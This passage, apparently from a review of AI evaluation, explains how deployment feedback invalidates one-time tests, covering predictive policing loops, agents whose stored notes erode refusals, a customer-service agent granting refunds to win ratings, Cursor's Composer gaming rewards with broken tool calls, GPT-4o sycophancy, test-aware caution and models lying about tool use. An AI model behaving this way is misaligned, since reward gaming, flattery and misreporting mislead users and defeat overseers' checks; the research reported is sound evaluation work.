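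Vaid and colleagues exempt diagnostic models from part of this problem. A model that detects a broken bone on an X-ray describes the patient's present state, and later treatment can't change whether the bone was broken when the hospital took it. A single test before release is therefore easier to defend for a diagnosis than for a forecast, as long as someone can check the diagnosis independently.

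### Outcomes that a decision hides

Some decisions prevent anyone from learning the outcome. A lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that evaluators have to judge a new system with data collected under the decisions it is supposed to improve.

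Suppose a lender's new model would approve 600 of its past applicants. The lender gave loans to 500 of them, of whom 20 defaulted, and refused the other 100. The default rate for all 600 would be between 3.3% (20 in 600), if everyone refused would have repaid, and 20% (120 in 600), if none of them would have. Collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't narrow this range. If the lender needs a rate below 25%, evaluating the model on these records is enough. If it needs a rate below 5%, it has to assume something about the people it refused, or lend to some of them and see whether they repay.

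### Oakland's drug-crime records

Police forces have a milder version of the same problem, because residents report some crimes but officers discover others only where they patrol. Predictive policing software uses past records to forecast where crime will occur, and commanders send patrols accordingly. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) tested a published algorithm from PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, on drug crimes recorded in Oakland, California. The algorithm is adapted from earthquake models, so each recorded crime raises the forecast for its area, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks, and the effect fades with time.

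They first checked whether the records were biased. Drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere. Using a national health survey and a synthetic population of the city, they estimated that drug use was spread far more evenly. The algorithm, run for every day of 2011, would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups. There was no feedback at this stage, because the simulated patrols did not affect the records.

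To add feedback, Lum and Isaac increased the number of crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent patrols and put the extra crimes into the next day's data. The gap between forecasts for targeted areas and for other areas then widened over the year.

Critics of Lum and Isaac's study objected that PredPol uses crime reports instead of arrests, that people don't always take drugs where they live, and that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that the data did include reports that led to no arrest, and that about 65% of the incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because a health survey provides an independent estimate of it. Lum also argues, correctly, that the feedback result doesn't depend on the estimates of drug use. But it does depend on the assumption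 that a patrol finds 20% more crimes, and the study has no data on the size of that increase.

### Balls in an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, show why the loop can run away. They imagine one officer, two districts and an urn of coloured balls, red for district A and black for district B. Each day:

1. The officer draws a ball, goes to the district of that colour and puts the ball back.
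2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to that district's crime rate.
3. If there is a crime, the officer adds another ball of the same colour.

Each ball represents a crime record, and the share of each colour is the model's estimate of where crime happens. Suppose the crime rate is 10% in district A and 11% in district B. District B then has 11/21, or 52.4%, of the crime, so ideally 52.4% of the balls would be black.

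With equal numbers of each colour, the next ball added is black 52.4% of the time, which is right. But once 52.4% of the balls are black, the officer also goes to B more often, and the next ball is black with probability

(0.524 × 0.11) / (0.524 × 0.11 + 0.476 × 0.10) = 54.8%.

The share of black balls therefore keeps rising past the correct value. The difference between the districts enters the records twice, once through the crime rate and again through the number of visits. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run the officer goes only to B. If the two crime rates are equal, the shares settle at a random level that depends on the starting balls and early chance events. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely.

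The long run can be very long, though. Each black ball is only 1.1 times as likely as each red one to lead to another ball of its color being added. By the time the red balls have doubled, the black ones have grown by a factor of 2<sup>1.1</sup>, or 2.14, so the ratio of black to red has risen by 7%. If the urn starts with 50 of each, it would typically take more than a trillion recorded crimes before nine patrols in ten went to B. The loop is a practical danger when crime rates differ more, when the initial records are already lopsided, or when old records expire so that recent patrols dominate.

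All three applied when Ensign and colleagues used the Oakland data. Their simulation had 3.69 drug incidents a day in the busiest area and 2.82 in the second busiest. The urn started with 609 balls for the busiest area and 379 for the other, and each ball had a 1% chance of being removed each day. In proportion to its incidents, the busiest area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days its share moved towards 100%.

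Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because they enter the records no matter where the officer is sent. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the paper's formula gives the busier area a long-run share of about 60%, which is three percentage points too high. This is a much smaller error, but the calculation assumes that residents' reports reflect the true crime rate in both areas and that patrols don't affect how much residents report.

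The correction discards some of the crimes the officer finds. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the two colours differ. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patrols go to A and 100 to B. The officer finds about 90 crimes in A and 11 in B, so A appears to have about eight times as much crime. But the second ball differs from the first only 10% of the time in A and 90% of the time in B, so the officer keeps 9 records from A and 9.9 from B. District B now has 52.4% of the records, which is correct. Weighting each crime in inverse proportion to how often police visit the district would have the same effect without discarding data.

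In the simulations, this correction brought the urn to the right shares. It also worked for PredPol's algorithm when Ensign and colleagues filtered only its inputs, though the forecasts remained noisy. But it can't recover anything about a district that police never visit, and it assumes that an officer is equally good at spotting crime in both districts. If officers search more people per visit in A, the corrected records will still exaggerate crime there.

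### Evidence from real police forces

These studies simulate the loop, as does *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), in which patrols in Baltimore were more evenly spread on the first day than about a year later. Evidence from real use is more limited. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that analysed PredPol's actual predictions, notes that few independent reviews exist because vendors haven't released their raw data. According to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), The Markup found that predictions were often orders of magnitude higher in neighbourhoods that were not predominantly white. That is strong evidence of unequal targeting, but biased records could cause such targeting without any feedback. To detect a loop, researchers would need to know where patrols went and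 how the records changed as a result.

The urn model also leaves out deterrence, since its patrols find crimes but never prevent them. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) cites a study that found substantial reductions in property crime when marked cars patrolled areas chosen by HunchLab, another program, and other studies that found no advantage over traditional crime mapping. Where patrols deter crime, a correct forecast will look wrong afterwards, as with the hospital model that saved 20 lives. Deterrence lowers recorded crime and discovery raises it, so the direction of the error may differ between burglary and drug possession.

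### Keeping an earlier test meaningful

One way to check whether a forecast is still right is to keep some people away from its effects. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) proposes giving a group of people ordinary care without scores and using their outcomes to update the model. In the first example, about 40% of the high-risk patients in this group would die, which would show that the model had remained correct.

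The size of the comparison group is both a statistical and an ethical problem. With 100 high-risk patients, the 95% margin of error on a 40% death rate is about 10 percentage points, and with 1,000 it is about 3. But if a score saves 20 lives per hundred, withholding it from 1,000 such patients would lead to 200 avoidable deaths. A hospital could justify a comparison group only while the benefit was uncertain, or while it was introducing the software ward by ward and some patients had to wait anyway.

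Recording which patients staff acted on is easier, and Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals start immediately. If staff acted on 70 of the 100 warnings and 12 of the other 30 patients died, the 40% forecast looks right. This check works only if those 30 patients were typical of the 100. If doctors ignored the warnings for patients who seemed well, fewer than 12 would die even though the model was correct for the whole group. It would help to record why staff acted, too.

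Such records don't by themselves make retraining safe. Vaid and colleagues tried excluding patients whom staff had treated because of a prediction, and separately tried giving the model an input that identified them. Neither fully restored performance. Excluding these patients also leaves fewer examples of the outcome the model has to learn. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and accepts that this leaves the system less data to learn from.

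Evaluators can avoid much of the difficulty by measuring whether people do better when staff use the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend cluster-randomised trials, which give the model to a random selection of caregivers. Balcarcel and colleagues similarly suggest randomising whole hospital units. Randomising groups helps because a doctor who learns from the model's warnings may treat all her patients differently. In the first example, such a trial would show 20 deaths per hundred high-risk patients with the model and 40 without it. In the radiotherapy example, it would show 80 survivors per 200 patients with the model and 100 without it. The trial would be correct in both cases, while the change in AUC would suggest the opposite.

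These trials are expensive and can take years, and by the time one ends, doctors may have better treatments or the developers may have a newer model. A trial also measures the effect of the whole policy, including how often staff follow the model's warnings. If staff followed 70% of the warnings during the trial and later follow only 20%, the benefit may shrink even though the model hasn't changed.

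Developers can also change what the model predicts. A "prediction under intervention" gives a patient's risk under a stated treatment, such as 40% without it and 20% with it. Evaluators compare each patient's outcome with the prediction for the treatment that patient received, so the 20 deaths in the first example would support the model instead of counting against it. Building such a model requires data from large randomised trials, or records detailed enough to account for why doctors chose each treatment. If doctors used to give the treatment mainly to fitter patients and the records don't show who was fitter, the model will overestimate how much the treatment reduces risk.

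## Systems that learn from their own deployment

A hospital's risk model stays the same until its developers retrain it, so the hospital knows which version it tested. Other systems change in ordinary use. An agent that keeps notes can behave differently after each task, and at least one company retrains a coding model on its users' reactions several times a day. Chatbots change more slowly, when developers train new versions on users' ratings or on text that older models wrote. The faster a system changes, the sooner its test results become outdated.

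### Notes that change an agent's behaviour

Many agents built on language models learn from their work without any change to their parameters. After each task, the software condenses what happened into a short note and stores it. When a new task *x* arrives, the software retrieves the most relevant notes, *M*(*x*), and adds them to the prompt. The output is then

*y* = π<sub>θ</sub>([*x*; *M*(*x*)]),

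where π<sub>θ</sub> is the language model. The parameters θ are fixed, but the memory *M* grows, so a test with an empty memory describes only the agent's first day.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested whether notes from harmless work make an agent less safe. Agents based on seven language models built up notes from ordinary tasks on websites or in a simulated home. The researchers then gave them harmful requests and measured the attack success rate, the share of requests that led to unsafe behaviour. It rose for all seven models on all three safety tests. These are the results for four of the models on two of the tests:

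| Model | Web test: before | Web test: after | Household test: before | Household test: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 50% | 21.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 23% | 30.1% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 61% | 24.5% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 53% | 25.3% | 28.6% |

Longer prompts can worsen a model's behaviour whatever they contain, so Zhao and colleagues also replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's attack success rate on the web test was 38% with these instructions, close to its original 37%, but 51% with notes the model had gathered during use. The increase therefore seems to come from the content of the notes. They describe how to get things done, and harmless tasks give an agent no experience of refusing.

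Some of the increase reflects agents becoming more competent. On the household test, in 18% to 39% of the cases that turned from safe to unsafe, the notes mainly helped the agent format its commands correctly, so it had looked safe partly because it was bad at the task.

When agents kept adding notes during use, the success rate of attacks on them rose early and never returned to its starting level. Storing examples of refusals reduced the problem, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks. An evaluator who reran only the safety test after that change would miss the drop in completed tasks.

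Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a larger change in a coding agent. Before it had any notes, the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code and completed 0.6%. After three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, it refused 54.4%, completed 20.6%, and did neither for the remaining 25%. Telling the agent to treat its notes as references and make its own decision raised refusals to 66.9%, still far below the original level.

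The change can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on 10 queries every 10 rounds. Its results were stable until round 60, when they collapsed. According to the logs, the agent had received a high rating shortly before for granting an unreasonable refund, and had begun to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. A test at round 50 would have given no warning. This was one simulated run with few test queries, so it shows that such a collapse can happen but not how often.

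Agents can also write software tools and keep them for later. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first had to unpack an ordinary archive and could save the tool it wrote. The next archive might contain a file path designed to overwrite something outside the chosen folder. Across eight language models, agents handled the second task in a pair unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. Someone who checked only whether the tool completed the first task would have approved it.

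### Parameters that change during use

In continual learning, a system updates its parameters as it works. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a January 2026 essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains the consequences with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware and has limited ability to exploit known security flaws. After its release, CodeBot updates its parameters whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

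CodeBot's test results could become outdated over six months. CodeBot may learn about exploiting flaws from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. It may learn to behave more cautiously when a conversation looks like a test. It may also refuse less, because many users who object to a refusal have a good reason for their request. Suppose 95 out of 100 such users are legitimate and the other five want to attack someone. If CodeBot answers them all, all 100 are satisfied, so a system that learns from satisfaction would not learn that five of the answers were harmful.

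The essay concludes that evaluations of such a system expire, and that continuing checks would have to replace one-time approval. It distinguishes continual learning from memory because a company can delete a harmful document but has no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from a model's parameters. This justifies treating the two differently after something goes wrong, but the experiments with notes show that an evaluation can also expire while the parameters stay fixed.

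Experiments with self-training support the concern about refusals. In a method called Absolute Zero, a model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and trains on the results. Shao and colleagues found that all the models they tested had become less safe after this training, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. When they ran the method for 200 steps and tested every 10 steps, safety declined gradually. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to only 62.75%. Some of these models started as base models, which have had little safety training to lose, and none of them learned from live users. However, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes how ordinary fine-tuning can also erode a model's safety training, even when the data is harmless.

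The essay also assumes that frontier models, the most capable available, don't yet learn during use. It calls continual learning at scale for such models "pretty far by AI timelines". Two months later, according to Daily Dose of Data Science, the code-editor company Cursor described "real-time RL" for its coding model, Composer. Cursor turns users' reactions into reward signals, trains the model on them, and can release an updated version as often as every five hours. Cursor argues that real users are better for this than simulated ones because people are much harder to simulate than computers.

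*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that a later version of Composer, Composer 2.5, rivals Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at coding. Cursor had also used the method on a narrower model, Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release each Tab checkpoint and collect the data for the next. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

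Strictly speaking, the essay's premise still holds, because each checkpoint is fixed while people use it and Composer is a specialised model. But if evaluators need a week to test a checkpoint, Cursor could have replaced it more than 30 times before they finish. The essay's conclusion therefore already applies to a widely used product, even though that product doesn't meet the essay's technical definition of continual learning.

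According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's post, programmers kept slightly more of Composer's edits (up 2.28%) and sent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups (down 3.13%). But Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. It produced broken tool calls, which let it avoid negative rewards, and put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. A test of whether Composer can write correct code wouldn't necessarily detect either behaviour.

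A more literal form of self-modification, in which a model edits its own parameters, is at an earlier stage. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an open model that did this in November 2026 and raised its score on held-out maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. It worked offline from graded practice problems, not from users, and each session started again from the original parameters. The Rio Times found no independent replication, and the researchers want a person to approve every model produced this way.

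### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Most chatbots learn from their users between versions. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, shows how this can go wrong even when a company tests the new version before release. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

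Developers train such a model by having it write responses, scoring them with several reward signals, and adjusting it to make high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably increased the shift towards sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI gave no results from training the model without the new signal.

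Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which score a model without live users, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' impressions.

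The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

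OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to block releases over behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before general release.

The A/B test was weak evidence because it used much the same measures as the training: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences and how much they used the model. If training on ratings teaches a model to please people at their own expense, more ratings of the same kind won't reveal the harm. A test designed for sycophancy might well have caught the problem before release. The case therefore shows that a single assessment needs at least one measure that the training didn't optimise, not that single assessments are hopeless.

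A small experiment suggests why users' opinions may not be enough. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students to fix faulty machine-learning programs using two chatbots, one designed to agree with their misconceptions and the other to correct them. The students did worse with the agreeable chatbot, but rated the two as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference. The students were novices, so experts might have noticed more.

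### Training for "Love" reactions

Meta published a more controlled test of training on user reactions. People who use its chatbot can attach a heart, called a Love reaction, to a reply, and they do this for about one reply in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a separate model to predict these reactions. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight its training gave to the predictions. In a live A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts:

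| Weight on predicted Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.72% | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The chatbot trained to earn Love reactions (hearts) learned to say goodbye. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. When this reward had the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said "bye" repeatedly to people who hadn't finished talking. Both versions trained for Love reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and had lower safety scores. The reward was also biased against proper refusals, which rarely get hearts.

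The 28% increase means 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. Its 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 37%, and the interval for the 9.7% increase is 0.7% to 19%. These calculations treat every prompt as independent, but Meta assigned whole users to each version, and one person may give many hearts. The real uncertainty is therefore probably larger, and the 9.7% increase could be due to chance.

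Before this experiment, the prediction model had worked very well as a static test. On a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, its scores for 10 earlier chatbot versions had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in real Love reactions. None of those versions had been trained to raise the score. Once a chatbot was trained to raise it, the score still predicted more Love reactions, but it no longer distinguished a better reply from an unnecessary goodbye. Han and colleagues ran only one round, so they didn't find out whether a prediction model trained on reactions to the new chatbot would encourage even more goodbyes.

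### Training on text that older models wrote

New models also learn from text that earlier models wrote, whether developers generate it on purpose or collect it from the web. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, showed that quality can decline when each model trains on the previous one's output. Rare material tends to disappear first. If something makes up 1% of the data and the next model learns only from 100 random examples, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it, in which case the model can't learn to reproduce it for later models.

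In one experiment, a small language model became worse over several generations of training on text generated by its predecessors. The decline was minor when researchers kept a random 10% of the original human-written text in every generation.

A simple calculation shows why keeping old data helps. Suppose each generation estimates an average from 100 measurements, then generates 100 artificial measurements around its estimate for the next generation. The first estimate uses real measurements and has an expected squared error of *v*. If every generation discards the old data, each new estimate adds its own sampling error to the previous error, so the expected squared error is 2*v* after two generations and 10*v* after ten.

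Now suppose that every generation keeps all the earlier measurements and adds new ones. The second generation's new data are half of the total, so their sampling error adds only *v*/4. The third generation's are a third of the total and add *v*/9. After ten generations the error is

*v*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100) = 1.55*v*,

and it never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times *v*.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) proved that the same pattern holds in linear regression. In experiments with small language models and models that generate images and molecules, performance declined when artificial data replaced the real data, but not when the two accumulated.

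Training on all the accumulated data requires more computing power with each generation. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore let the data accumulate but trained each generation on a subset of fixed size. Performance declined slowly instead of collapsing. *Strong Model Collapse*, by Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), uses "collapse" to mean that a model stops improving as its training set grows, and finds that as little as one artificial example in a thousand can cause this. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked instead whether errors grow without limit. The finding is compatible with the optimistic results, because a model can avoid unlimited errors and still gain little from more data.

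This undermines the assumption that the next version, trained by the same method, will be at least as good, though it doesn't change a version already in use. Average scores may hide the decline if rare cases disappear first, so evaluators need to report results separately for cases such as rare languages or unusual illnesses.

### What one test can still certify

A single test can certify a version of a system that doesn't change afterwards, including its notes and tools. In some of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the agents' notes were complete before the safety test and couldn't change after it. A test with those notes loaded covers the system that people will use, even though the agent learned from experience. If an agent can add notes during deployment, the result covers only the notes it had when it was tested.

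A test can also support the release of a changing system if something enforces a limit on the changes. Suppose an assistant gives unacceptable answers to 2% of test questions, and the company allows up to 5%. Before each update takes effect, software compares the new version with the tested one and blocks the update if more than 3% of answers have changed in substance. Even if every change is for the worse, the error rate on those questions can't exceed 5%. The comparison has to be with the tested version, because if the software compared each update with the one before it, ten updates could change 30% of the answers without breaking the rule.

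Evaluators assess the rule for accepting updates once, and the software keeps checking the updates. This is similar to how regulators of medical devices sometimes approve a plan for changes in advance. The evaluation's result covers only the kinds of question included in the software's check.

Random variation makes small limits hard to enforce. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, its measured refusal rates on two separate samples of 500 can differ by 2.7 percentage points even when the model hasn't changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) first compares runs of an unchanged model to measure how much apparent drift is noise.

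A limit on how far the parameters move would be easier to apply but much less informative. The Rio Times reports that GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's parameters and raised the small model's score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. A change that small could presumably also remove a safeguard.

Penalties are weaker than limits too. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes training that minimises a loss of the form

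*L*<sub>pref</sub> + λ*R*,

where *L*<sub>pref</sub> is lower when the model satisfies current preferences better, *R* measures its distance from earlier approved versions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (An optional further term draws on stored preferences.) The training will still accept a unit of extra distance if it reduces *L*<sub>pref</sub> by more than λ. Meta used a penalty of this kind to keep its chatbot close to the original model, and the chatbot still learned to say goodbye too often.

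The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests enforcing limits on drift and separating the parts of a model that produce safe behaviour from the parts that learn. It also hopes researchers will be able to check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals survive each update, but says the methods aren't mature. Such checks would need access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have. Behaviour can be checked now, but the essay warns that a system that learns from everything it encounters may also learn from the checks. The company would have to keep the test questions and their results out of the system's training data and memory. Otherwise, later scores might show only that the system had learned to pass the tests.

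## Simulating deployment before release

A developer about to release a new chatbot often has millions of recent conversations between people and the old one. Evaluators can have the new model answer the same messages to see how it behaves on ordinary requests, without inventing any. Williams and colleagues tried this method, which they call deployment simulation, on several of OpenAI's GPT-5 models and compared its forecasts with what happened after release. They also measured how much of the forecast error arose because people's conversations with the new model differed from those with the old one.

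### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Evaluators choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. Software searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking before.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, another language model with fixed instructions, the grader, counts how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
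5. After release, evaluators run the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with about 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data. They left out business customers, conversations with attached files and software that calls the models directly, so the rates may not hold for those uses. Of the 20 categories of misbehaviour they tracked, 11 were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output.

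Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts in every group of traditional tests as tests.

### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One was to use OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, the collection of user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other was to assume that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one.

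For disallowed content, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases (92%), while Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where neither model produced any violations, so the prompts showed no change in either direction. When Williams and colleagues included the other categories, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84% of changes this large.

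An evaluator can't rely on the 92% before release, because nobody knows yet which rates will change by that much. A more useful measure would be how often the simulation gets the direction right when it forecasts a large change. In the published figures for disallowed content, it forecast a large change about 12 times and got the direction right in 10 of them.

The forecasts of the rates themselves had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 forecasts. But some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so any method that roughly separates common from rare ones will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for simply carrying over GPT-5.2's rates. These are five of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies:

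| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, simulated forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Overall, the simulation was no better than assuming the old rates (*p* = 0.66). It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. When a new model behaves much like the old one, the old rate is already a good estimate, and the simulation adds errors of its own.

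The old rate doesn't help predict a new kind of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something, first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found after the release that their search of simulated replies would have caught it beforehand, but they tested this on only one, fairly common behaviour. The simulation was much worse at estimating how often the behaviour would occur than at detecting it, and its forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low.

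OpenAI's blog post about the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, meaning that the researchers put them on record before seeing the results. But Williams and colleagues registered two sets of forecasts. They registered the first on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered the second set on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the outcomes. They then found and corrected two errors in the figures for the simpler methods. The simulation's advantage in forecasting rates over Challenging Prompts, the existing test, had a *p*-value of 0.13 for the March forecasts, 0.006 for the April ones and 0.047 after the corrections. They say that this last result shouldn't count as confirmation. The forecasts made before the release are therefore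 only weak evidence that the simulation beats the existing test.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation doesn't reproduce the real product, for example if a search tool works differently. It can also be wrong because people have different conversations with the new model. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, Williams and colleagues could separate these causes by having it reply again in conversations that people had really had with GPT-5.4. The conversations were then the right ones, so any remaining difference from the real rate came from the simulated environment. They write 5.4 → 5.4 for the rate in this run, and 5.4 → 5.2 for the original forecast, in which GPT-5.4 replied in conversations from GPT-5.2. For each category,

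forecast / real rate = (5.4 → 5.2) / (5.4 → 5.4) × (5.4 → 5.4) / real rate.

The first fraction on the right is the effect of using older conversations, and the second is the effect of the environment. Suppose the real rate is 40 per 100,000, the 5.4 → 5.4 run gives 20, and the forecast was 30. The environment halved the rate and the older conversations raised it by half, so the two errors partly cancelled and the forecast was 25% too low. A developer who fixed only the environment would have forecast 60, which is 50% too high.

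Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment therefore accounts for a factor of at least 8 in the error for calculator hacking, since 21/2.5 is 8.4. Williams and colleagues suspect the main fault was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's. They have since corrected this.

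The factor of 2.5 directly measures how much the change in conversations affected the test. It combines deployment feedback, such as users asking for different things because GPT-5.4 was better at them, with outside drift, such as a new school term. The two could have partly cancelled, but together they never changed a rate by more than a factor of 2.5. A decision that would have been the same at 2.5 times the forecast rate was therefore safe from their combined effect. For example, a forecast of 4 per 100,000 could have risen to 10, which is within a limit of 20 but over a limit of 8.

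Outside drift may account for much of that factor. Misbehaviour rates typically varied more from week to week while a single model was in service than from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a release. It still suggests that evaluators should use the most recent conversations they have.

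This result covers two neighbouring models in the same product. GPT-5.4 came out about three months after GPT-5.2, and people could use it for the same things in the same way. A model that could run a firm's accounts unattended would get requests that appear in no earlier conversation, and 2.5 does not apply to those. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that their results would hold after a sudden change in what a model can do. They also measured the real rates between one and three weeks after release, too soon to see habits that take months to form, such as Google users learning to ignore advertisements.

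The simulation is also a static test of single replies, because the user's messages are fixed and nobody answers the new model. If GPT-5.4 were more likely to draw a user into a harmful exchange over 20 turns, replying once in old conversations would reveal little of that tendency. The 5.4 → 5.4 run includes conversations that GPT-5.4 had shaped from the start, so the factor of 2.5 reflects their average effect. But an average over hundreds of thousands of conversations can hide a serious effect on a few users. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

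OpenAI has since made the method part of its releases. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol will produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5, but 40% more disallowed sexual content (0.07% of replies instead of 0.05%). OpenAI compared the new model's simulated rates with the old model's simulated rates, instead of its real ones, so that faults common to both simulations would cancel. Simulated rates for GPT-5.5 differed from its real rates by a median factor of 1.2, but this comparison tests only the simulated environment, because the conversations came from GPT-5.5 itself.

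OpenAI had also published estimates for GPT-5.5 before releasing it, but never fairly checked them, because it had since changed the simulation so much that the forecasts and the real rates were no longer comparable. To build a record of accuracy, a developer has to keep using the old measuring method until it can compare the forecasts with the real rates.

### Agents, public data and rare failures

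Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they act on things outside the conversation. Copying every system an agent might use is often impractical, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulating model a record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services. The tools' responses can therefore change with what the tested model does, but the employee's requests stay fixed.

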